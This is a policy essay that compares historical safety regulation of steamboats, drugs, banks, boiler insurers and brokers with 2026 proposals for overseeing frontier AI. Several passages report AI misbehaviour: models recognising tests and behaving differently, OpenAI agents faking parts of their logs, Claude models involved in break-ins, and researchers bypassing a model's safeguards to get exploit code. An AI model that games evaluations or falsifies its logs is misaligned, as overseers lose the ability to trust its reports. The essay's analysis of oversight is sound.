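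The actual rate averaged 0.0024, about 63 percent below the projected average of 0.0064. Given how much people travelled, that is roughly 80 fewer explosions in eight years. But the gap was narrowing by 1860. If the projected rate had kept falling at the same speed, it would have reached the actual 1860 level in about 1864. So the improvement may have been coming anyway, and the Act may have brought it forward by several years.

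Eight years is a short period to support this conclusion, and boiler equipment was changing at the same time. Around 1850, engineers got glass gauges that stayed clear enough to show the water level, and builders began to use wrought iron instead of cast iron for the ends of boilers. More boats also had a separate pump, called a "doctor", that kept feeding water to the boilers while the boat was stopped. This probably mattered a great deal, because most explosions happened at or near docks. The lack of a significant break in 1848 or 1850 makes it less likely that these changes explain the whole drop. But the data cannot separate the effect of the law's pressure test from the effects of its licences and locked valves.

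The economists also made a mistake in the F statistic they used to check whether the pattern really changed in 1852. The statistic here measures how much better two separate equations fit the data than one. They printed 5.31, but the sums in the paper give about 3.9. A minus sign in place of a plus seems to explain most of the difference. The result is still significant because 3.9 is above the threshold of 2.71.

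Mashaw judges the 1852 system a success, but accepts that it accelerated an existing trend. A much more skeptical reviewer of one of Mashaw's books, writing in the Claremont Review of Books, argues that safety agencies usually take credit for improvements in technology, and that American highway deaths per passenger-mile fell about as fast before the national road safety agency existed as afterwards. In the reviewer's view, steamboat owners already wanted to avoid explosions, and the government's useful contribution was research into how to do so.

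This is a good objection to a simple comparison of deaths before and after a law, but a weaker one to the regression, which allows for the earlier trend and still finds a large drop. The research had also been available since the 1830s, though few engineers had read it. The service tested how boilers performed and licensed thousands of engineers and pilots, so the reviewer is wrong to say that it regulated only boiler specifications and ignored their operators. The evidence seems to favor Mashaw, but only for a law with standards, salaried inspectors and real penalties.

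### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier developer admit a permanent team of outside evaluators with employee-like access. They could check whether the company was following its stated safety practices and report incidents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei wanted them to examine the training process as well as finished models. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

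These evaluators could see far more than the steamboat inspectors of 1838, but they might be no more independent. David Victor, a professor of public policy who advises the nuclear industry's peer-review body, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that Amodei's plan lacked the independence it needed. In October, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* described unanswered questions, including who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see and whom they would report to.

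A dispute at OpenAI that month showed why those details matter. The company fired three safety researchers, two of whom said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an evaluator learns much less if employees are afraid to talk. The 1852 Act gave engineers a reason to report defects, since one who kept quiet about a defect could lose his licence.

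Anthropic has recognised the danger of lenient inspectors. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for federal law, would require frontier developers to hire independent evaluators. It also proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Burke's informants described the same problem in 1848. But a draft bill that Anthropic later shared privately with lawmakers would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

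On 30 November Amodei went further and asked Congress for compulsory tests, run by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Licensing would let the government keep out testers who are incompetent or too friendly with the companies they test. The proposal would also let officials block a model's training or use in some circumstances.

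An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. They must publish a redacted summary and share the audit report with the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*). New York's law originally required only one audit, when a developer became large enough to be covered (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

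TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations". The complaint has some merit. The auditors check whether a developer is following its own safety framework, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The framework gives them something to check against, which the inspectors of 1838 lacked, but the company writes it. If a framework says only that the developer will take "appropriate" precautions, the auditor must either guess what that means or accept the company's interpretation.

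Ramzanali and Lenhart say California will soon designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks. If the state approves the verifiers and can remove bad ones, they should have more reason to be strict than an auditor who answers only to the client. The arrangement would still be weaker than the 1852 system, in which inspectors worked for the government.

### Bank examination as a closer model

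A boiler inspector examined an object, but most of what an AI inspector needs to know is in a company's records and practices. Bank examiners have long worked with this kind of evidence. American law requires a full examination of most banks every 12 to 18 months, and regulators assign teams of examiners to the largest banks all year. The examiners work for a public agency and have a legal right to see the books, and a bank cannot replace an examiner it finds too strict.

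An examiner might compare a sample of loan files with the bank's written policy. If the policy says a senior officer must approve every large loan, the examiner looks for the approvals. Examiners also judge the quality of management and how much money the bank has available to absorb losses. They rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (likely to fail) and keep the rating secret, partly to avoid frightening depositors. If the bank doesn't fix a serious problem, the agency can order it to change its practices, fine it or remove its officers.

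An examiner at an AI company could use much the same methods. If the company has promised in its framework not to run dangerous tests on computers connected to the internet, the examiner could pick twenty recent tests and check the network settings for each. The examiner could also compare the model the company evaluated with the one it released, in case someone altered it afterwards, as the boilermaker altered the *Sultana*'s boiler. Neither check requires understanding why the model behaves as it does.

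Bank supervisors with inside access did not always act on what they learned, however. By January 2010, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints related to sales incentives at Wells Fargo. The agency later admitted that it had not followed them up properly, and the scandal over unauthorized accounts did not break until 2016. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. Evaluators based inside an AI company could fail in the same way if they can only make recommendations, or if nobody with the power to give orders reads their reports.

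### Models that recognise a test

AI models are harder to inspect than boilers because they have no known breaking point. Some models can also detect tests and may behave differently during them, whereas a boiler holds the same pressure whether or not an inspector is watching.

Cars provide an earlier example of this second problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests, partly from the movement of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls up for the test and down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. American regulators made the deception public in 2015.

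Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to recognise emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model can recognise the test, though recognising it does not prove that the model will behave differently.

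Models can also mistake a real environment for a test, as Claude models did in the break-ins of 2026 when they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Trying to make a model safe by convincing it that everything is a test would therefore be unwise.

Measuring cars in ordinary use was the remedy for Volkswagen's trick, and a similar approach would partly work for AI. Evaluators inside a company could compare a model's behavior in tests with records of what it does for customers and staff, while protecting customers' privacy. They could also check whether the training process rewarded the model for looking good to testers. But they shouldn't rely on ordinary use to reveal the worst behavior. A model that would help build a biological weapon only in rare circumstances might behave perfectly in millions of conversations.

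The locked safety valve may therefore be a better precedent than the pressure test. It limited the pressure even if the engineer misbehaved after the inspector left. An AI company could similarly restrict what a model's computer can connect to, and keep activity logs that the model cannot change. OpenAI's agents were able to fake parts of their logs in 2026, so an inspector could start by checking who or what can edit the logs.

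## Approval before sale

Steamboat inspectors examined boats one at a time, but boilermakers never had to prove that a new design was safe before they sold it. With medicines, the burden of proof changed over time. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, officials had to find something wrong with a medicine or its label after it was on sale. By 1962, a company needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a medicine, and had to supply the evidence itself. People who call for an "FDA for AI" want to shift the burden of proof in the same way.

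### Contaminated serum and the Act of 1902

In 1901 doctors treated diphtheria with antitoxin made from horse blood. The St. Louis health department made its own, partly from a horse named Jim. Jim caught tetanus and officials destroyed him, but some of the infected serum still reached patients. Thirteen children died, according to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002). Soon afterwards, contaminated smallpox vaccine killed nine children in New Jersey.

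Congress responded with *An Act To regulate the sale of viruses, serums, toxins* (1902), usually called the Biologics Control Act. Nobody could sell a serum or vaccine across state lines unless the Treasury Secretary had licensed the establishment that made it. The surgeons-general of the Army, the Navy and the Marine-Hospital Service wrote the licensing rules, and Treasury officials could inspect a factory at any reasonable hour. The Act set no deadline for licensing decisions, so a maker still waiting for a decision could not sell.

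The licence covered the factory, and the maker did not have to show that the serum cured anyone. This suited Congress's concern, which was contamination.

### Elixir sulfanilamide and the Act of 1938

Most other medicines needed no licence. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and had checked the flavor, appearance and smell but not the toxicity. More than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal.

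The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) required a company to file an application, with reports of its safety tests, before selling a new drug. The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, had 60 days to respond and could extend this to 180. If the Secretary did nothing, the application took effect and the company could start selling.

### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

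In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly told Merrell that its application was incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, the FDA's 60-day review period started again. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide.

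The 1938 Act kept thalidomide off the American market only because one official was stubborn. The drug still reached American patients, because Merrell had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use. Many of their patients did not know the drug was experimental.

Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating high drug prices, already had a drug bill before Congress when the thalidomide story broke. Congress then passed a version of it as the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. The most famous new requirement was that companies provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug was effective, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative.

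Under the 1962 law, a company could also no longer start selling just because officials had not responded in time. Officials had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but if they missed the deadline, the company still had to wait for approval.

| Law | What the seller had to show | Who judged | If officials did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 (serums and vaccines) | The factory met the licensing rules | Treasury Secretary | No sale |
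| 1938 (new drugs) | The drug was safe | Secretary of Agriculture, through the FDA | Sale allowed after 60 days |
| 1962 (new drugs) | The drug was safe and effective | Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, through the FDA | No sale |

### Why approval suits drugs

A drug is a specific chemical, and its label gives a dose and the conditions it is supposed to treat. Researchers can therefore give it to some patients and a placebo to others, and count how many in each group get better. In the 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, about 200,000 children received the vaccine and about 200,000 salt water. Polio struck 28 per 100,000 in the first group and 71 in the second.

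The FDA can also withhold approval, and a company that has spent years developing a drug earns almost nothing from it until the FDA approves it. The company will therefore pay for expensive trials. Without this incentive, the government would have to pay for them or do without the evidence.

Even a good trial can miss a rare side effect, just as ten years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. If none of *n* patients has the side effect, the trial rules out only risks above about 3/*n*, which is 1 in 1,000 for a trial of 3,000 patients. The 1962 law therefore let officials require companies to keep reporting after approval, and let the Secretary suspend an approval at once if there was an "imminent hazard" to public health.

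A trial also tests only the product that patients received. Soon after officials licensed Salk's vaccine in April 1955, more than 260 people caught polio from vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories, according to the FDA. Two of Cutter's batches contained live virus. AI models don't vary between copies as vaccines can between batches, but developers change their products much more often than vaccine makers do.

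### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

Approval also delays useful drugs and discourages companies from developing some of them. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted the number of new drugs each year from the size of the prescription market in earlier years. The equation implied that without the 1962 law, companies would have kept introducing new drugs at about the old rate. Instead, the average fell from about 40 a year to about 16.

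Peltzman looked at sales to see whether the law had at least saved people from wasting money. If many of the drugs sold before 1962 had been useless, their sales should have fallen as doctors tried them and gave up, but he found little sign of this. After estimating the monetary value of the lost drugs, he concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their drug purchases.

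The timing is a problem for this argument, because introductions of new drugs had been falling since about 1959. They also fell in other countries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had not made the same change in its law. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. American regulation might explain the remaining factor of about two. That would still be a large effect, but much of the decline had other causes, such as easy discoveries running out.

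Peltzman's evidence about waste is weaker. Most patients recover from minor illnesses anyway, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing. The 1962 law made the FDA review drugs it had cleared only for safety between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 the agency had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products (31 percent) as not effective. Some of these were near-duplicates, so the share of new chemicals that were useless may have been different, but ineffective products had clearly stayed on the market.

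The 1962 law probably kept some good drugs from patients, though fewer than Peltzman thought, and it gave doctors much better evidence about the drugs they could prescribe. An AI approval law could also keep useful products from people. This harm would be hard to see, just as nobody can identify the patients whom a missing drug would have saved.

### Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a major history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a minimum amount of experimentation combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. This definition excludes laws that only require tests and licences that a company can get by filling in a form.

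Carpenter and Ezell think that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons. The product is hard to define, since a model can have many versions and many other programs can use it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, whereas drug regulators usually know roughly what side effects to look for. The harms can also spread to people who never used the model, while most of a drug's risk falls on the patient. Finally, one company may train a model, another modify it and a third sell it to the public.

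They do not rule out approval, but recommend first learning from milder forms of AI regulation and improving the tests. This order is sensible, and drug law developed in roughly that way. But it depends on governments waiting for good tests before they start blocking models, which the US government didn't do.

### The suspensions of June 2026

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might vet new models much as the FDA vets drugs. Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* recounts how the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then had to reassure the technology industry. On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before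 wider release. The order stated that it authorized no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the government used a different power and sent Anthropic an export control directive. It barred foreign nationals, even inside the United States, from using either version of a model Anthropic had released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a few trusted partners. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both off for everyone, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The directive was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

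The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got a list of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users got Fable back the next day.

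OpenAI had a milder experience. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had agreed to this as a short-term step but did not want it to become the usual process. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and the public launch followed on 9 July. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) confirms the request for a delay and the launch date.

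Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and said companies decide for themselves when to release a model. That may correctly describe the executive order, but Anthropic had just lost its newest products to a government directive, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

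A drug company has much more protection than Anthropic had. Under the 1962 law, officials who want to refuse an application must first offer a hearing, and the company can appeal to a court. An order withdrawing an approval must state the findings behind it. Anthropic said the letter it received did not explain the security concern in detail (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, 2026). Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute suggested in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the government's approach might be worse than an FDA for AI. That seems right for a company planning a release, because the FDA is slow but companies at least know what evidence it requires.

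### Amodei's agency and the White House's answer

In June Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed basing AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly passengers in it. A qualified third party, which could be an agency or a licensed private firm, would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protections against political favoritism.

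In the same essay, Amodei calls for a faster FDA. He points out that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and thinks AI will soon produce more and better drugs than that process can handle. This is consistent, since he thinks the dangers of AI are growing while new drugs may become safer, but it also shows that an approval agency can become too slow for the products it reviews.

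Other AI leaders proposed weaker oversight than Amodei. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts his plan with a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry-funded standards body. OpenAI's plan included evaluators who could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The White House rejected the idea of an approval agency. Its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI," according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*. Krishnan said that needing a team of lawyers to release a model would slow progress. At the time, OpenAI was still waiting to release GPT-5.6 to the public.

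Congress is still considering whether to require approval before sale. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review a powerful model (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework, not yet a bill, that would require federal approval for high-risk systems, according to *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

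Anthropic's draft bill is narrower than a reader of Amodei's essay might expect. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The judge could halt it only to prevent a foreseeable catastrophe in the near future that met the casualty and damage thresholds in California's law. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

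| Proposal | What the developer must do before release | Who can stop the release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Nothing, since testing is voluntary | Nobody, under the order itself | Release allowed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Test for serious risks | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release allowed |
| American AI Security Act | Give the NSA the model and its safety tests | The NSA, by making recommendations the developer must adopt | Release allowed after the deadline |
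| Jayapal's framework | Show that a high-risk system is safe | The federal government | No release |

Of these, only Jayapal's framework works like the drug law of 1962. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill follows the 1938 rule, which treats a regulator's silence as approval, and Anthropic's draft leaves the government to prove danger, as it had to before 1938. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* argues that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they have designed it. The gap between Amodei's essay and the draft partly supports that view. But Anthropic also has an honest reason to want a judge involved, because it lost its newest products to a letter sent on a Friday evening.

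The rule for what happens when the reviewing agency doesn't respond matters most if the agency is short of staff. An overworked agency would let dangerous models through unexamined under a 1938-style rule, which treats silence as approval, but would hold up every model, including harmless ones, under a 1962-style rule, which requires explicit approval. The stricter rule seems justified only for the few models that might cause irreversible harm, and only if the agency has enough experts to meet its deadlines.

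### A product with no single use

The FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the condition on the label. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, and do so in about a fifth of American prescriptions, but these uses still involve a doctor and a patient. A frontier model has no equivalent label. The same model may help a student with an essay and a hospital with its records, and nobody can run a trial for each use.

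A regulator could instead test only for a few severe dangers, as Amodei suggests. That makes the list of tests manageable, but the tests then have to show that something will *not* happen. By the same arithmetic as for side effects, showing that a safeguard fails less than once in a million requests would take about three million requests without a failure. Even that many would be enough only if attackers made requests at random, but they search for ones that work.

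Aydoğan Ağlarcı reports that Anthropic and government testers spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before its release. Three days after the release, the government was responding to a way to bypass them. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to meet that standard, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an interest in saying so, but it is hard to see how any current model could pass a test that allowed no bypasses.

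An approval agency would therefore need a rule about which bypasses are serious. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting one that scores a bypass by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Under such a rule, an exploit that Haiku 4.5 could also write would score low on new ability. Without a rule, officials have to decide case by case, as they did in June.

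### Approving something that keeps changing

A drug's formula usually stays the same for years after the FDA approves it. AI developers change their products constantly, and some of the changes are safety repairs. Anthropic built its new filter for Fable in less than three weeks. If every change needed a new review of up to 60 days, users would have to wait for repairs as well as new abilities. But exempting all changes would mean a developer could get approval for a cautious model and then make it less cautious.

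Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would require a new review after "substantial modifications", so its reach would depend heavily on how officials defined that phrase. Regulators can also miss a change, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. During development, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful than originally planned, and key FAA officials did not know. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

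The FDA has a more promising method for medical devices that use AI. Since 2022, American law has let a manufacturer submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without further approval. A frontier developer could get advance permission to tighten a filter, but would need another review to give the model new tools or train it further. A plan couldn't cover abilities that the developer doesn't expect to appear.

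### Harm before the first sale

No company sold thalidomide in the United States, but it still harmed Americans because Merrell handed it out for testing. Congress therefore regulated testing as well as sale in 1962. The law let officials require animal tests before human trials, records of the results, and signed agreements from the doctors involved. It also generally required doctors to get their patients' consent. Today a company must notify the FDA before starting a human trial and can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.

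This part of drug law may be the most useful for AI, since several of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests. Some bills in Congress already cover more than the release of a model. *The Frontier Act*, published by Rep. Trahan's office, defines catastrophic risk to include developing and storing a model as well as using it. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the same office, describes a bill that would require large developers' safety frameworks to cover internal use. But a framework is a company's own plan, and neither provision by itself would let an official stop a test.

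A legislature could copy the 30-day notice for the riskiest experiments, such as giving a new model hacking tools or letting it direct its own research. The developer would describe the experiment and its precautions, and could go ahead if the agency didn't object. This would be much less work for the agency than full approval, and officials could check concrete details, such as whether the test computers were connected to the internet.

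The threat of blocking a sale may also weaken over time. A drug company can do very little with a pill it isn't allowed to sell, but an AI company can use an unreleased model to write code and help train its successor. It could therefore refuse to satisfy the regulator and still benefit from the model.

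## Insurers, engineering codes and self-regulation

Federal steamboat inspectors had no authority over boilers on land. In 1880 an American mill owner could install almost any boiler and run it at almost any pressure, because most states had no law against it. Private bodies filled much of the gap. Insurers inspected boilers because they would have to pay if one exploded, and engineers wrote design rules that states later made compulsory. In 2026 several AI companies proposed their own private body to set standards for frontier models.

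### How boiler insurance worked

In 1854 a group of Manchester engineers and manufacturers founded an association, later known as the Manchester Steam Users' Association, to prevent boiler explosions. Members paid a subscription, and its engineers examined their boilers and told them what to repair. The association offered no insurance at first. Its chief inspector, Robert Longridge, soon left for a new company that inspected and insured boilers, and in the 1860s the association began to guarantee the boilers it had passed.

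A discussion group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, came to the same idea, and on 30 June 1866 some of them founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. According to the history published by the company, now called HSB, they reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer, while insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and would guarantee its quality. Hartford lost money if it passed a bad boiler, whereas a steamboat inspector under the 1838 Act earned five dollars whether or not the boiler later blew up.

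Before issuing a policy, the company sent an inspector to check the boiler for corrosion, cracks and faulty valves. It could then refuse to insure the boiler, insist on repairs or a lower pressure, or charge more. Inspectors returned regularly, which also discouraged owners from becoming careless once insured. If a boiler exploded anyway, the company paid up to the limit of the policy, and its engineers studied what had gone wrong. By 1888 the company had turned this experience into specifications known as the Hartford Standards, which the boilermakers' trade association adopted a year later.

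Rough arithmetic shows why inspection was profitable for insurers. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, counts more than 2,000 American boiler explosions in the society's first decade, the 1880s, and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. A boiler therefore had at least a 1 in 500 chance of exploding each year. If an explosion cost the insurer $5,000, claims would average at least $10 per boiler each year. An insurer that could prevent three-quarters of explosions would save at least $7.50 per boiler, and would profit if inspection cost less than that. Boiler insurers usually spent more on inspections than on claims.

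It is harder to say how many explosions insurers prevented. They boasted that few of the boilers they insured exploded, but they had refused to cover the worst ones, and careful owners were probably more likely to buy a policy. The explosion counts also came largely from people who sold inspections. ASME gives no source for its figures, and Hartford published the best-known national list in its own magazine.

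### Britain's inquiries after explosions

A House of Commons committee considered compulsory boiler inspection in 1870 and 1871 and rejected it. Members feared that owners would feel less responsible for a boiler once an official had approved it. They preferred to require owners to prove, after an explosion, that the boiler had been in good order, much as Congress had done for steamboats in 1838. The historian Peter Bartrip describes the long argument in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980).

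Parliament settled on a milder law, the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882, which left preventive inspection voluntary. The owner of a boiler that exploded had to tell the Board of Trade, a government department, within 24 hours or pay a fine of up to £20. The Board could send an engineer to investigate, and in serious cases it could set up a formal court that included an engineer and a lawyer. The court could order whoever was at fault to pay the costs of the inquiry.

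The Act gave Britain an explosion count that did not come from insurers. In a typical year over the next quarter-century, the Board recorded roughly 60 to 70 explosions and fewer than 30 deaths, compared with about 50 explosions and 75 deaths in private lists from the 1860s. The rise in explosions is probably misleading, since the Board also counted minor failures that the private lists had missed. The fall in deaths is more convincing because deaths are hard to overlook, but boilers were improving and more owners were buying insurance, so the fall can't all be attributed to the Act.

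In 1901 Parliament finally required a competent person to examine factory boilers at least every fourteen months. Owners could use an insurer's engineer, so the law mostly made compulsory what many of them were already paying for.

The 1882 approach would suit AI break-ins fairly well. OpenAI could limit what METR and Redwood Research examined in 2026, whereas a Board of Trade engineer didn't depend on the boiler owner's goodwill. An AI version would require developers to report any serious incident promptly and give a public investigator access to the logs. The investigator would publish the findings so that other developers could learn from them. This would be easier to adopt than inspection because it wouldn't need an agreed standard for a safe model. But an inquiry comes only after the harm, so it is useful mainly for accidents that society can survive.

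### How a private code became law

Massachusetts created a five-member Board of Boiler Rules after the 1905 explosion at Brockton and another at a shoe factory in Lynn. The board was a state body, with members representing boiler makers, boiler users, insurers and operating engineers, although ASME's history credits the society with assembling it. The board's rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and set requirements for details such as rivets.

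Other states then began writing their own rules, which caused difficulties for manufacturers who sold across state lines. Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps, one for each state standard.

ASME set up a committee in 1911 to write a single boiler code. Its members included two boilermakers, a steel producer, two professors and an insurance engineer. Some manufacturers opposed any limit on pressure, and railroad managers wanted different inspection rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The committee still finished the first edition, which is dated 1914.

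The ASME code became binding only where a state or city passed a law requiring boilers to meet it. In 1919 state and local officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that a boiler approved in one state would be acceptable in another. An inspector commissioned by the Board could check a boiler for several states, and many of these inspectors worked for insurers. By 1924 the Board had 338 commissioned inspectors, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

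This division of labor seems sensible, since engineers knew how thick a plate should be but only governments could forbid the sale of thinner ones. It also depended on engineers having enough experience to base a code on. The 1914 code came 26 years after the Hartford Standards, which themselves drew on two decades of inspections and claims. A committee writing a code for frontier models today would have much less experience to draw on, and much of it would concern models that companies no longer sell.

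Committee members can also use a private code against their competitors. In 1971 a small company, Hydrolevel, was selling a new device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading maker of such devices was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for them. The executive's company obtained an ASME letter suggesting that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, with help from the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for Hartford Steam Boiler. Its salesmen then showed the letter to customers. Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable under antitrust law.

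### How FINRA polices brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body funded by an industry to make and enforce rules for its members, usually under a public agency. Its president, Robert Cook, says in *Advancing FINRA's Mission with AI* that it oversees more than 3,200 firms. FINRA examines firms' records, investigates complaints, and can fine or expel brokers. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that most brokerage firms can hardly do business without belonging to it.

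The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. It must approve FINRA's rules and can change them, and a broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). FINRA's predecessor had more freedom. According to the Cato Institute, Congress widened the SEC's powers in 1975, after experience had shown that the private regulators fell short of what was needed. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

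Critics think FINRA is still too gentle. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, has said some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", but it didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year. A consulting firm that works with securities lawyers found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it.

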